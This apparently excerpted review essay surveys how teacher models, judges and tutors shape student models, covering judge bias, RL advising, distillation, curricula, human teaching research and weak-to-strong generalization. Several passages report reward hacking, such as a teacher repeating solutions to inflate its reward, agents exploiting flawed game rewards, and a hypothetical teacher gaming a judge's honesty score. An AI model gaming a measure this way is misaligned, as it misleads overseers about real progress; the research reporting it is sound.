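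Changing the order of the answers can have a larger effect. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose between summaries in 1,200 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The judges picked the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs. Choosing at random would give 50%. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as they are likely to be when a judge compares several attempts by the same student.

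A preference for the first answer is a systematic error, but shuffling the order of the answers makes it behave more like a random one. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shuffles the answers while training the student. The accuracy of one judge it tested changed by 46.2 percentage points depending on the order.

Judges also fail to apply one standard across cases. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, asked judges to compare four answers in pairs and found cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They treat cycles as mostly random errors, which repeated sampling would reduce. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found contradictions that sampling noise could not explain, even with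 the prompt and option order fixed, so taking more samples from such a judge would not remove them.

### What inconsistency does to the student

Few experiments have varied a judge's consistency and then measured the student, and the three described here did not test refusals or honesty. The most direct one concerns rewording. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model *R* to give an answer *y* and its paraphrase *ỹ* similar scores. If *s* is the score in the training data, the loss is

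$$(R(y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(R(y)-R(\tilde y))^2$$

The second term penalises inconsistency, and α sets its weight. The table shows how often each reward model scored the better of two answers higher, before and after changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typing errors and different formatting.

| Type of request | Standard reward model | Consistency-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
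| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, either to show to the user or to fine-tune a student. The consistency-trained model gave better results in both cases, winning up to 59% of comparisons, even though it was less accurate on the original benchmark. However, a language model judged those comparisons, and the consistency-trained reward model was also trained on extra paraphrased data, which may account for some of the gain. On safety it was less accurate than the standard model even after the changes, perhaps because its training data did not specifically cover safety.

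Liu and colleagues gave one judge four sets of instructions and trained a 14B student with each. They scored the students on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests.

| | Instructions 1 | Instructions 2 | Instructions 3 | Instructions 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 85.7% | 82.0% | 76.8% | 84.2% |
| Cases with a cycle | 6.7% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| Student's score | 50.6 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
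| Student's score with cycles removed | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.4 | 52.9 |

When cycles were not removed, the judge with the fewest cycles produced the best student, despite being the least accurate. But that judge also declared more ties, which left fewer verdicts that could form cycles. Removing cycles raised the student's score every time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The student scores 50.6 in the first column but 51.6 in the paper's main results, for what appears to be the same setting.

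*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how a judge gave its verdicts on answers to medical and scientific questions. Scores from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, and produced better students in 10 of 16 comparisons. But the scores also produced fewer ties, so the student had more differences to learn from. Repeatability alone was a poor guide in another comparison, where judges that gave a verdict without an explanation were the most repeatable but produced the best student in only three of 16 settings.

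### When the teacher is too uniform

A developer could make a teacher perfectly repeatable by always using its most likely answer. This may be sensible when the teacher gives verdicts, but when it writes examples, the student may need to see that a question has several good answers. The GRACE score of Panigrahi and colleagues also favours variety.

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2 into a smaller model on biomedical questions. Making the teacher's answers more random made the students resemble it only slightly less. Students trained on a single answer per question gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. Training on five answers per question raised the similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.353, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, though these students also trained on more text.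 In another experiment, the students' answers varied about as much as the teacher's.

A teacher with varied answers can still produce a student whose answers vary little. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) compared safety teachers fine-tuned for two and five passes through their data. The five-pass teacher still wrote fairly long and varied answers, but its student's answers became much less varied and its student's benchmark scores fell sharply. Developers therefore have to measure variety in the student as well as in the teacher.

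Some uniformity may help with safety. Students trained on o1-mini's plain refusals were safer than those trained on its full set of answers, but a student that refused too much would also have passed that test.

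## What has reinforcement learning shown about teaching agents?

Researchers who train game-playing programs can measure a teacher's skill and consistency over hundreds of games, then see how well its students learn. In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, and its *reward* is a number that measures how well it is doing, such as points in a game. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The experiments below measured game scores or accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, not aligned behaviour.

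### Advice on a budget

In *action advising*, the teacher watches the student play and occasionally tells it which move to make. The two agents can differ in design as long as they share a set of possible moves. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let each teacher give up to 1,000 pieces of advice to a beginner at Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The student trained for 1,000 games, and the advice was enough to cover about half the moves in one good game.

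To decide when advice was worth spending, they used the teacher's *Q-values*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the teacher expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, and the importance of a state is

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's importance is the difference in value between its best and worst moves. If the moves available in an empty corridor are worth 900 and 880 points, the importance is 20. If a ghost is close and the moves are worth 900 and 200, it is 700. Students learned faster when teachers saved their advice for important states, and faster still when the students announced each move in advance and teachers corrected only important mistakes.

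*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) compared these rules using the same teacher policy throughout, so only the timing of the advice differed. The table shows average scores over 1,000 training games for two students. One student has a cruder description of the game and can't learn to play as well.

| When the teacher gives advice | Weaker student | Stronger student |
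|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| On the first 1,000 moves | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| In important states | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| On mistakes in important states | 2,086 | 3,430 |

The stronger student gained 33 points when the teacher gave all its advice immediately, and 350 points from the same amount of advice when the teacher used it to correct mistakes in important states, which spread it over about 240 games. Part of that advantage comes from tuning, since the researchers adjusted the threshold for an "important" state by hand.

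Weak players could also be useful teachers. In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, agents that could score only about 2,600 points advised students capable of about 3,800. Students learned faster when the teachers corrected their mistakes, and they then overtook the teachers because they kept receiving rewards from the game after the advice ran out.

### The best player was not the best adviser

Fachantidis and colleagues also varied who gave the advice. They trained six agents that differed mainly in how they valued future points. Each agent played 500 games alone and then advised beginners on every fourth move. The best player averaged 3,634 points, while the two most helpful teachers averaged only 2,608 and 2,493. The agent that averaged 2,493 was the worst player of the six, yet it improved all five kinds of student it advised.

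The two most helpful teachers also had the steadiest scores. The researchers measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of a player's scores divided by their mean:

$$c_v=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

This ratio was 0.28 (698/2,493) for the worst player and the same for the other helpful teacher. It was 0.33 for the best player and ranged from 0.44 to 0.48 for the other three agents.

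Fachantidis and colleagues point out that a Q-value is only accurate if the teacher goes on playing. A move towards a distant group of pellets may be excellent for an agent that can carry out the rest of the plan, but fatal for a beginner that follows it for only one move. Occasional advice therefore has to be good whatever the student does next. Teachers similar to their students did not always give such advice, and one significantly harmed a student that valued future points exactly as the teacher did.

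A larger test gave weaker support for steadiness. The researchers trained 30 more agents, which developed different policies despite identical settings. The student's score had a rank correlation of −0.3 with the teacher's coefficient of variation and +0.3 with the teacher's average score. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but the second fell just short, so the experiment doesn't show that steadiness matters more than skill. Each measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the students' ranks.

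A steady score is also different from repeatable supervision. These teachers always recommended the move with the highest Q-value, so they gave the same advice whenever they met the same state. Their scores varied because the game is partly random. The result is therefore weak evidence that a judge with more repeatable verdicts would teach better.

### Copying the teacher, then letting go

*Policy distillation* trains the student on the teacher's preferences over all the available moves. *Policy Distillation* (2015) applied it to Atari games. Q-values are expected points, so the researchers had to convert them into probabilities. The standard conversion turns values of 10.2 and 10.0 into 55% and 45%, which hardly distinguishes the two moves, so the researchers expected to need sharper targets. Dividing the values by 0.1 before the conversion gives 88% and 12%. Image classifiers, by contrast,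 often teach better with softened targets. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) describes an Atari student that had 7% of its teacher's parameters and played at least as well.

A student that only imitates has little reason to surpass its teacher. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning:

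$$\mathcal L_k=\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda_k\,H(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}})$$

The last term is the cross-entropy between the two policies, measured in states the student reaches (as in on-policy distillation), and λ<sub>*k*</sub> is its weight at step *k* of training. The researchers tested this on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, with scores scaled so that 100 is human performance. The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7, and the student was larger.

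| Weight on imitating the teacher | Student's final score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 41.2 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over the first 10% of training | 59.4 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over the first 20% | 60.8 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over the first 40% | 53.1 |
| Falls from 2 to 0 over the first 40% | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically during training | 56.9 |

With a constant weight, the student stayed near its teacher's level and did much worse than a student with no teacher. But the same teacher was very useful early in training. With the automatic weight, the student matched the teacher's final score after about a tenth of the experience the teacher needed.

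The automatic method also reduced the influence of a bad teacher. In another experiment, each task had a specialist teacher, but the specialist for laser tag against one opponent had never learned to play. The method quickly reduced the weight on imitating it to zero. The student still learned the game because a different specialist had mastered a version with three opponents. The method worked because the reward came from the game and not from the teacher. A developer who measures honesty only by the teacher's judgement would not have this independent check.

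### Choosing the student's next task

A teacher can also help without being able to do the task. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) used a simple program to choose what the student practised next. The program received only the student's scores and favoured tasks where those scores were changing fastest. Falling scores counted as well as rising ones, because they meant the student was forgetting.

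In one version, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the latest change in the score on task *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is a running average of these changes. The program updates the average and then sets the share of practice *p<sub>i</sub>* for each task:

$$g_i\leftarrow \alpha r_i+(1-\alpha)g_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{|g_i|/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{|g_j|/\tau}}$$

α controls how quickly old changes fade from the average, and τ controls how strongly the program favours the fastest-changing task. The table shows an invented student learning to add numbers of one, two and three digits, with α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. All scores start at zero, so each task gets a third of the practice in the first round.

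| Round | Scores after the round (1, 2, 3 digits) | Running averages | Next round's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.30, 0, 0 | 91%, 5%, 5% |
| 2 | 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.30, 0.05, 0 | 88%, 7%, 4% |
| 3 | 90%, 50%, 0% | 0.15, 0.23, 0 | 30%, 63%, 7% |
| 4 | 90%, 90%, 10% | 0.08, 0.31, 0.05 | 8%, 86%, 6% |
| 5 | 40%, 95%, 20% | −0.21, 0.18, 0.08 | 50%, 37%, 13% |

In round 5 the student forgets how to add one-digit numbers, and the share of practice spent on them rises from 8% to 50%. Without the absolute value in the formula, that share would fall to about 1%.

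Versions of this rule beat the best hand-designed curriculum on nine-digit addition. In Minecraft, the rule matched a hand-designed curriculum for crossing a four-room maze, a task the student couldn't learn by practising only on the full maze. Each result comes from three runs, and the researchers discarded some failed Minecraft runs.

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) identifies two weaknesses in this rule. It can keep assigning a task the student has nearly mastered, as it does after round 2 in the example. It also can't tell whether the student is ready to learn a task or the task is still too hard, because the score isn't changing yet in either case.

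### Rewarding the teacher for the student's success

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, used reinforcement learning to train the teacher itself. Their 7B teacher, developed at the company Sakana AI, receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. Apart from two small terms that stop the averages from hiding single difficult tokens, its reward is

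$$r=\operatorname{mean}\bigl[\ln p_S(\text{solution}\mid\text{question, explanation})\bigr]-3\,\operatorname{mean}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\bigr]$$

The first term is high if the explanation makes the solution likely under a student model's probabilities, *p<sub>S</sub>*. The second compares the two models at each token of the explanation, where the teacher has the solution and the student has only the question. It penalises steps that would make no sense to someone without the answer. For example, if an explanation that simply states the answer has a first term of −0.1 and an average KL of 0.9, and the KL is given a weight of 3, its reward is −0.1 − 3 × 0.9 = −2.8. A step-by-step explanation with values of −0.3 and 0.2 gets a higher reward, −0.9, even though it makes the solution less likely under the student model.

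Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned students on explanations of about 17,000 problems. They compared these students' average scores on two mathematics tests and one science test with those of students that had much larger teachers.

| Source of the reasoning | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| QwQ (32B) | | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 46.6 | 71.5 |
| Sakana's 7B teacher | 49.5 | 73.2 |

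The 7B teacher produced better students than R1, a model almost 100 times larger. The margins were small, and one of the tests has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer on it accounts for more than half of the 32B student's advantage. With only 1,000 training examples, the advantage was larger, at 5.1 points for the 7B student and 5.8 for the 32B student. Unlike the small teacher, R1 had to solve the problems itself. The small teacher also had help from R1, because Cetin and colleagues first fine-tuned it on R1's reasoning.

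Another comparison used two 7B teachers, one trained to explain known solutions and one trained in the usual way to solve problems. Students trained on a teacher's text and then went through reinforcement learning themselves. They scored 50.5 with the explaining teacher and 38.6 with the problem-solving one, below the 40.8 they reached with no teacher. Training a teacher to solve problems was therefore a poor substitute for training it to explain, although the explaining teacher's early practice on R1's reasoning may account for some of the gap.

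More recent work trains teachers through conversation. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded an 8B tutor according to how much a 1.7B student's accuracy on a mathematics problem rose after several turns of tutoring. The student's parameters never changed, so it learned only within the conversation. The student solved 36% of the problems alone, 48.6% with the untrained tutor and 69.0% with the trained one.

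The simulated students had different preferences, such as wanting a plan or a comparison of two methods, and the tutor had to infer them. A filter kept unsuitable messages from reaching the student, so some of the gain came from learning to satisfy the filter. But training on varied students also helped the tutor teach students with no preference, which reached 76.2%, compared with 63.1% when the tutor had trained only on students with no preference.

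Before distillation begins, *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains a teacher to continue correctly from the student's partial reasoning. This addresses a problem other researchers found, that teachers become less competent when they have to continue long stretches of a student's writing. The training rewards the teacher for reaching the right answer, not for what the student later learns. Other researchers apply the idea of rewarding improvement to critics.

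A better teacher has a limited effect on how much a student improves. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) paired many students with many teachers over ten attempts at each task. The student's identity explained 80–96% of the variation in improvement, and the teacher's explained 1–13%. Still, any given student's final accuracy was 9 to 16 percentage points higher with the best teacher than with the worst.

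### When the measure of progress is wrong

A teacher trained on its student's progress has an incentive to exploit flaws in how developers measure that progress. When Cetin and colleagues removed the KL term from their reward, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it. This made the solution very likely under the student model, so the teacher's reward was high. But students trained on this text scored 34.1, about five points lower than before training.

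Tutors have the same incentive to give away the answer. Xu and colleagues blocked messages that revealed it, but they tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, so a correct answer that relied on a good hint could count as learning. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) found that a reward for learning can favour either teaching or giving the answer, depending on how researchers measure learning.

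The student's own reward can be flawed too. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, trained a soldier in StarCraft, a war game, to kill an enemy from behind a barrier. The soldier lost 0.3 points per step, so it lost 300 points if it wandered until time ran out. It earned about 20 if it killed the enemy without being harmed, and lost only about 15 if it walked up to the enemy and died. Students of a poor teacher learned to die quickly. They scored far higher than a soldier that wandered, but the habit made the intended strategy harder to learn. Matiisen and colleagues found that their agent could earn almost full reward in the first Minecraft task by circling backwards around the room. A curriculum program that receives only scores would record either habit as progress.

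The same problem would arise if a developer rewarded a teacher for raising the honesty score that a model judge gives a student. The teacher could raise the score by making the student more honest, or by making it write in a style that the judge wrongly scores as honest. To tell which had happened, the developer would need to test the student in situations the teacher had not prepared it for, using a measure that played no part in the teacher's reward.

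## What does research on human teaching predict?

People who know a subject well don't always teach it well, and education researchers have spent decades studying why. Their findings don't establish which model a developer should choose as a teacher, but they suggest hypotheses to test. The studies of people discussed below measured knowledge or practical skill, mostly in mathematics and science, and none measured aligned behaviour or a human equivalent such as honesty.

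### Knowing the subject and knowing the mistakes

A teacher's knowledge of the subject helps pupils modestly. Hill, Rowan and Ball (2005), in *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement*, followed 1,190 first-grade and 1,773 third-grade pupils in 115 American schools. They measured each pupil's progress in mathematics over a year and tested the teachers. Some test questions needed only ordinary knowledge, such as the value of *x* in 10<sup>*x*</sup> = 1. Others needed knowledge particular to teaching, such as judging which of three unusual ways of multiplying 35 by 25 would work for any two whole numbers.

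If a teacher scored one standard deviation higher, pupils gained about 2.25 points more over the year. The average gain was 58 points in first grade and 39 in third, so the difference equalled half to two-thirds of a month of progress. Teachers' knowledge of how to teach reading had no significant effect on mathematics, which suggests that the test measured more than general teaching ability. But in first grade, only the lowest-scoring fifth of teachers had pupils who did noticeably worse, and above that level extra knowledge hardly mattered. If models behave similarly, a teacher's competence should matter up to a threshold that depends on how hard the material is. These results show no sign of the capacity gap, where a better teacher can do harm.

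Sadler and Sonnert (2016), in *Understanding Misconceptions*, describe a study of 181 science teachers and 9,556 pupils in seventh and eighth grade that also measured whether teachers knew what their pupils got wrong. Teachers answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions as their pupils and predicted the most common wrong answer to each. On 12 of the questions, at least half of the pupils who were wrong had chosen the same answer. One of these asked what happens to the wax when a candle burns away. The wax turns into invisible gases, but 59% of pupils thought it all melts and drips into the holder.

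The table gives pupils' gains over the year, in standard deviations of their scores at the start.

| What the teacher knew | Questions without a common misconception | Questions with one |
|---|---|---|
| Not the right answer | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| The right answer | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| The right answer and the common mistake | | 0.56 |

When pupils shared a misconception, a teacher's knowledge of the right answer added almost nothing to their learning unless the teacher could also predict the mistake. Teachers predicted it only 43% of the time. Years of experience did not explain the result, but other differences between the teachers might. About a quarter of the pupils did badly on a few simple reading and arithmetic questions, and these pupils made no significant gain on the misconception questions whatever their teacher knew.

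*The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge* (2020) repeated the study with 78 biology teachers and 2,749 older pupils. On questions where most pupils made the same mistake, having a teacher who could predict the most popular wrong answer raised a pupil's chance of answering correctly by about 10 percentage points, or 0.48 standard deviations, compared with having a teacher who knew only the right answer. It made no difference on questions where pupils' mistakes varied.

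Knowing a student's mistakes is different from resembling the student. When the science teachers got a misconception question wrong, most of them chose the wrong answer that was most common among pupils. On those questions they made the same mistake as their pupils, and their pupils gained the least. A developer could test this in models by asking several candidate teachers to predict which harmful requests a student will answer and which harmless ones it will refuse. If the human result carries over, the best predictor should produce the best-behaved student, even if another candidate is safer or writes more like the student.

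### What experts overlook

Mastering a subject can make it harder to see what beginners find difficult, a problem known as the *expert blind spot*. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked types of algebra and arithmetic problem by how hard pupils would find them. Some problems were equations, such as 6*x* + 66 = 90. Others put the same kind of calculation into words, such as finding a waiter's hourly wage when six hours' pay and $66 in tips come to $90.

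Pupils solved fewer than 30% of the equations but more than half of the word problems. Middle-school teachers expected this, and their ranking of the problems by difficulty had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual order. High-school teachers, who had studied more mathematics, thought the equations would be easier, and their ranking had a correlation of zero with the actual order.

These correlations are imprecise because there were only six types of problem, and the two groups of teachers also taught children of different ages. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, avoided this age difference by studying 48 trainees. Trainees with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve problems stated in words, whichever training programme they were on. Neither study tested whether pupils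 learned less from the experts.

In *Bothered by abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions were more abstract and less concrete. In a second experiment, novices taught by beginners did better at wiring the same circuit, but those taught by experts did better when they had to build a different circuit.

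A developer who tests aligned behaviour only on prompts like those in training might therefore pick a teacher model that resembles the beginner, because the expert's pupils may look worse until the task changes.

### Help that changes with the learner

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The zone depends on the helper as well as the learner, since a learner may manage a task with one teacher's help but not another's. Curriculum programs that track a game-playing agent's scores search for a similar zone, but they measure only the learner.

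David Wood and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for tutors, called *contingent tutoring*. In an experiment published in 1978, a tutor taught three- and four-year-olds to build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The tutor could give five levels of help: encourage the child in general terms, describe the block needed, point it out, place it ready for assembly, or put the blocks together while the child watched. The tutor moved up one level after each failure and down one after each success. Children taught this way later built more of the pyramid alone than children who had received only spoken instructions, only demonstrations, or a mixture of the two that did not depend on how they were doing.

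Off-policy distillation does not adjust to how the student is doing. On-policy distillation responds to what the student writes, but unlike Wood's tutor, it keeps correcting a student that has found the right answer by a different method. Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man teachers followed the contingent rule more closely, because they gave advice only about important mistakes.

Too much help can also hinder learning. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of research on instruction, explains that information a novice needs may be redundant for someone who knows more. For example, inexperienced trainees learned more from a wiring diagram with explanations written into it, while experienced ones did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that reading familiar information takes up limited attention.

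A language model may not suffer from redundant text for that reason. But some results from reinforcement learning fit the prediction that a given kind of help should stop working, and then start to hurt, as the student improves. In experiments by Schmitt and colleagues, imitating a teacher was very useful early in training but held the student back later. For aligned behaviour, this would predict that detailed example replies help a weak student but hold back a strong one, which might do better with a few difficult cases.

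### Choosing examples for a learner

Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths proposed a mathematical model of how a helpful teacher picks examples. The teacher chooses each example *d* in proportion to how strongly it would make the learner believe the true rule *h*. The learner, in turn, allows for the fact that someone chose the example in order to teach:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\;\propto\;P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d),\qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\;\propto\;P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

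*P*(*h*) is how likely the learner thought the rule was beforehand. Suppose a learner is working out when to refuse a request and considers two rules equally likely. The wide rule is to refuse every question about weapons, and the narrow rule is to refuse only requests for instructions. The teacher can show the learner one refusal, which can be of a request for bomb-making instructions, a request for nerve-gas instructions, or a question about when gunpowder was invented.

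A learner who thinks the teacher picks at random from the refusals that fit the rule would expect to see the bomb refusal half the time under the narrow rule and a third of the time under the wide one. After seeing it, the learner gives the narrow rule a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%, and the wide rule 40%. The gunpowder refusal fits only the wide rule, so it would raise that rule's probability to 100%. A helpful teacher of the wide rule therefore chooses among the three refusals in the ratio 40 : 40 : 100.

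| Refused request | Belief in narrow rule, if examples are random | Choice of a teacher of the narrow rule | Choice of a teacher of the wide rule | Belief in narrow rule, if the teacher is helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb instructions | 60% | 50% | 22% | 69% |
| Nerve-gas instructions | 60% | 50% | 22% | 69% |
| History of gunpowder | 0% | 0% | 56% | 0% |

The learner's belief in the narrow rule rises from 60% to 69% because a teacher of the wide rule would probably have shown the gunpowder refusal instead. If teacher and learner keep reasoning about each other this way, the belief settles at 75%. People seem to reason like this. In one experiment by Shafto and colleagues, people teaching the position of a hidden rectangle tended to mark its opposite corners, as the model predicts.

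Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't account for the teacher's intentions. It makes the example replies more likely whether someone chose them to make a point or at random, so a student model may not learn anything from the examples a teacher left out. Plain refusals of harmful requests, like those in the o1-mini experiment, fit both rules, so it is safer to include an example that fits only one, such as a helpful answer to the gunpowder question.

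The model also assumes that the teacher knows what the learner believes, but an expert with a blind spot does not. With language models, a developer can get around this problem by reading the student's probabilities directly. Cetin and colleagues used these probabilities to reward a teacher for explanations that made the solution likely under a student model. This reward is close to the first formula above.

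### Language models as tutors

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models as classroom teachers. The student, a 7B Qwen model, was tested on 166 mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. For each question, the teacher received only a list of the topics involved and taught them in a conversation of up to 30 turns. The student then answered the question with the conversation still in its context. The student's parameters never changed, so the study tested tutoring rather than training.

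The student scored 60.5% without help. The table shows its gain in percentage points with several of the teachers. Some of these teachers also taught a second time, using a set of worked example problems.

| Teacher | Gain | Gain when the teacher also had example problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (list of topics only) | 4.4 | |
| A copy of the student | 6.0 | |
| GPT-5 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 7.1 | 2.7 |
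| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.6 | |

More than half of the largest gain came from the list of topics. A copy of the student, which would itself score only 60.5%, taught as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. The best teacher beat that copy by 1.6 points, or fewer than three questions. *TeachBench* describes teaching as an ability separate from problem-solving, but it doesn't compare the teachers' gains with their own exam scores. It does show that much larger models were only slightly better at teaching this student.

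All three teachers that tried example problems became less effective, and the examples worked less well than the list of topics alone. This may be because, in the conversations, teachers with examples set them as exercises and corrected the student's errors one by one, without returning to the general idea. Responding to failure was therefore not enough, and contingent tutoring may depend on the content of the help as well as its timing.

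In physics and chemistry, the student did worse after every lesson. The list of topics alone lowered the student's physics score from 71.9% to 66.7%, while GPT-5's teaching lowered it only to 68.9%. In chemistry, GPT-5's teaching did no better than the list alone.

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models replied to pupils' mistakes in up to 296 conversations. Human raters judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made clear what to do next. Experts scored well above novices, and the larger models came close to the experts on average. However, size did not consistently predict quality. Mistral 7B did well on all four criteria, as did the far larger Llama-3.1-405B, while GPT-4 was good at diagnosing mistakes but weaker at telling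 the pupil what to do next.

The models did less than the experts to press pupils to check their answers and explain their reasoning, and their replies were longer and more polite. Raters preferred replies that pressed for accuracy and rated polite ones slightly lower. But the raters judged single replies, and nobody measured whether pupils learned anything from them. A developer who used such ratings to choose a critic would be assuming that replies that look like good teaching also change the student.

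### Where the analogy fails

Pupils work out what a teacher is trying to get across and ignore most of the rest, so they can learn long division from a teacher with a strong accent without picking up the accent. In distillation, by contrast, the student trains to match every word, including the teacher's mistakes, tone and habits. Research on human teaching therefore probably understates how much a teacher's incidental traits matter. It is a better guide to critics, which explain in words, than to on-policy distillation.

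Unlike a human teacher and pupil, two language models may also have started with the same parameters. If they did, training one to write like the other could change it in ways that don't occur in human teaching.

Finally, Sadler and Sonnert could count misconceptions because scientists agree on the answers to questions such as what happens to the wax when a candle burns. A developer has to decide when a student model should refuse before measuring whether a teacher model can predict the student's mistakes about refusal.

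## Can a weaker model teach a stronger one?

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run or whether the model describes it honestly. Their ratings of such work would contain errors, and a student model trained on those ratings might learn the errors too. Researchers hope that a capable student already has some idea of honest or safe behaviour from pretraining, so the teacher only has to bring it out. They use the term *weak-to-strong generalization* for cases where a stronger student trained on a weaker teacher's labels outperforms that teacher.

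### How much of the gap can a student recover?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor. Small teachers can also help in pretraining, but there the student learns from the actual text as well. Here, the student saw only the teacher's labels. Each experiment had three steps:

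1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of the best the student could do.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the student's improvement over its teacher as a share of the largest improvement expected:

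$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student scores no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's errors did not lower the student's score.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

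| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling (predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred) | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

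Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to alignment, and it gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues don't establish why, but suggest that a task is easier to teach if the student already represents it prominently. On several of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, so their knowledge was easy to elicit. Similar questions may have appeared in their pretraining data.

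To make reward modelling more familiar to the students, the researchers first trained them to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without showing them which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when the researchers also stopped training at the best point, but finding that point required correct labels, which a real weak supervisor wouldn't have. Familiarity therefore seems to explain part of the difference.

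### Students that copy errors

Stopping early helped because students were learning their teachers' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. With unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student a perfect copy of its teacher, with a PGR of zero.

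Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the teacher disagrees. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest student with the weakest teacher. It slightly hurt smaller students, whose own answers were less reliable.

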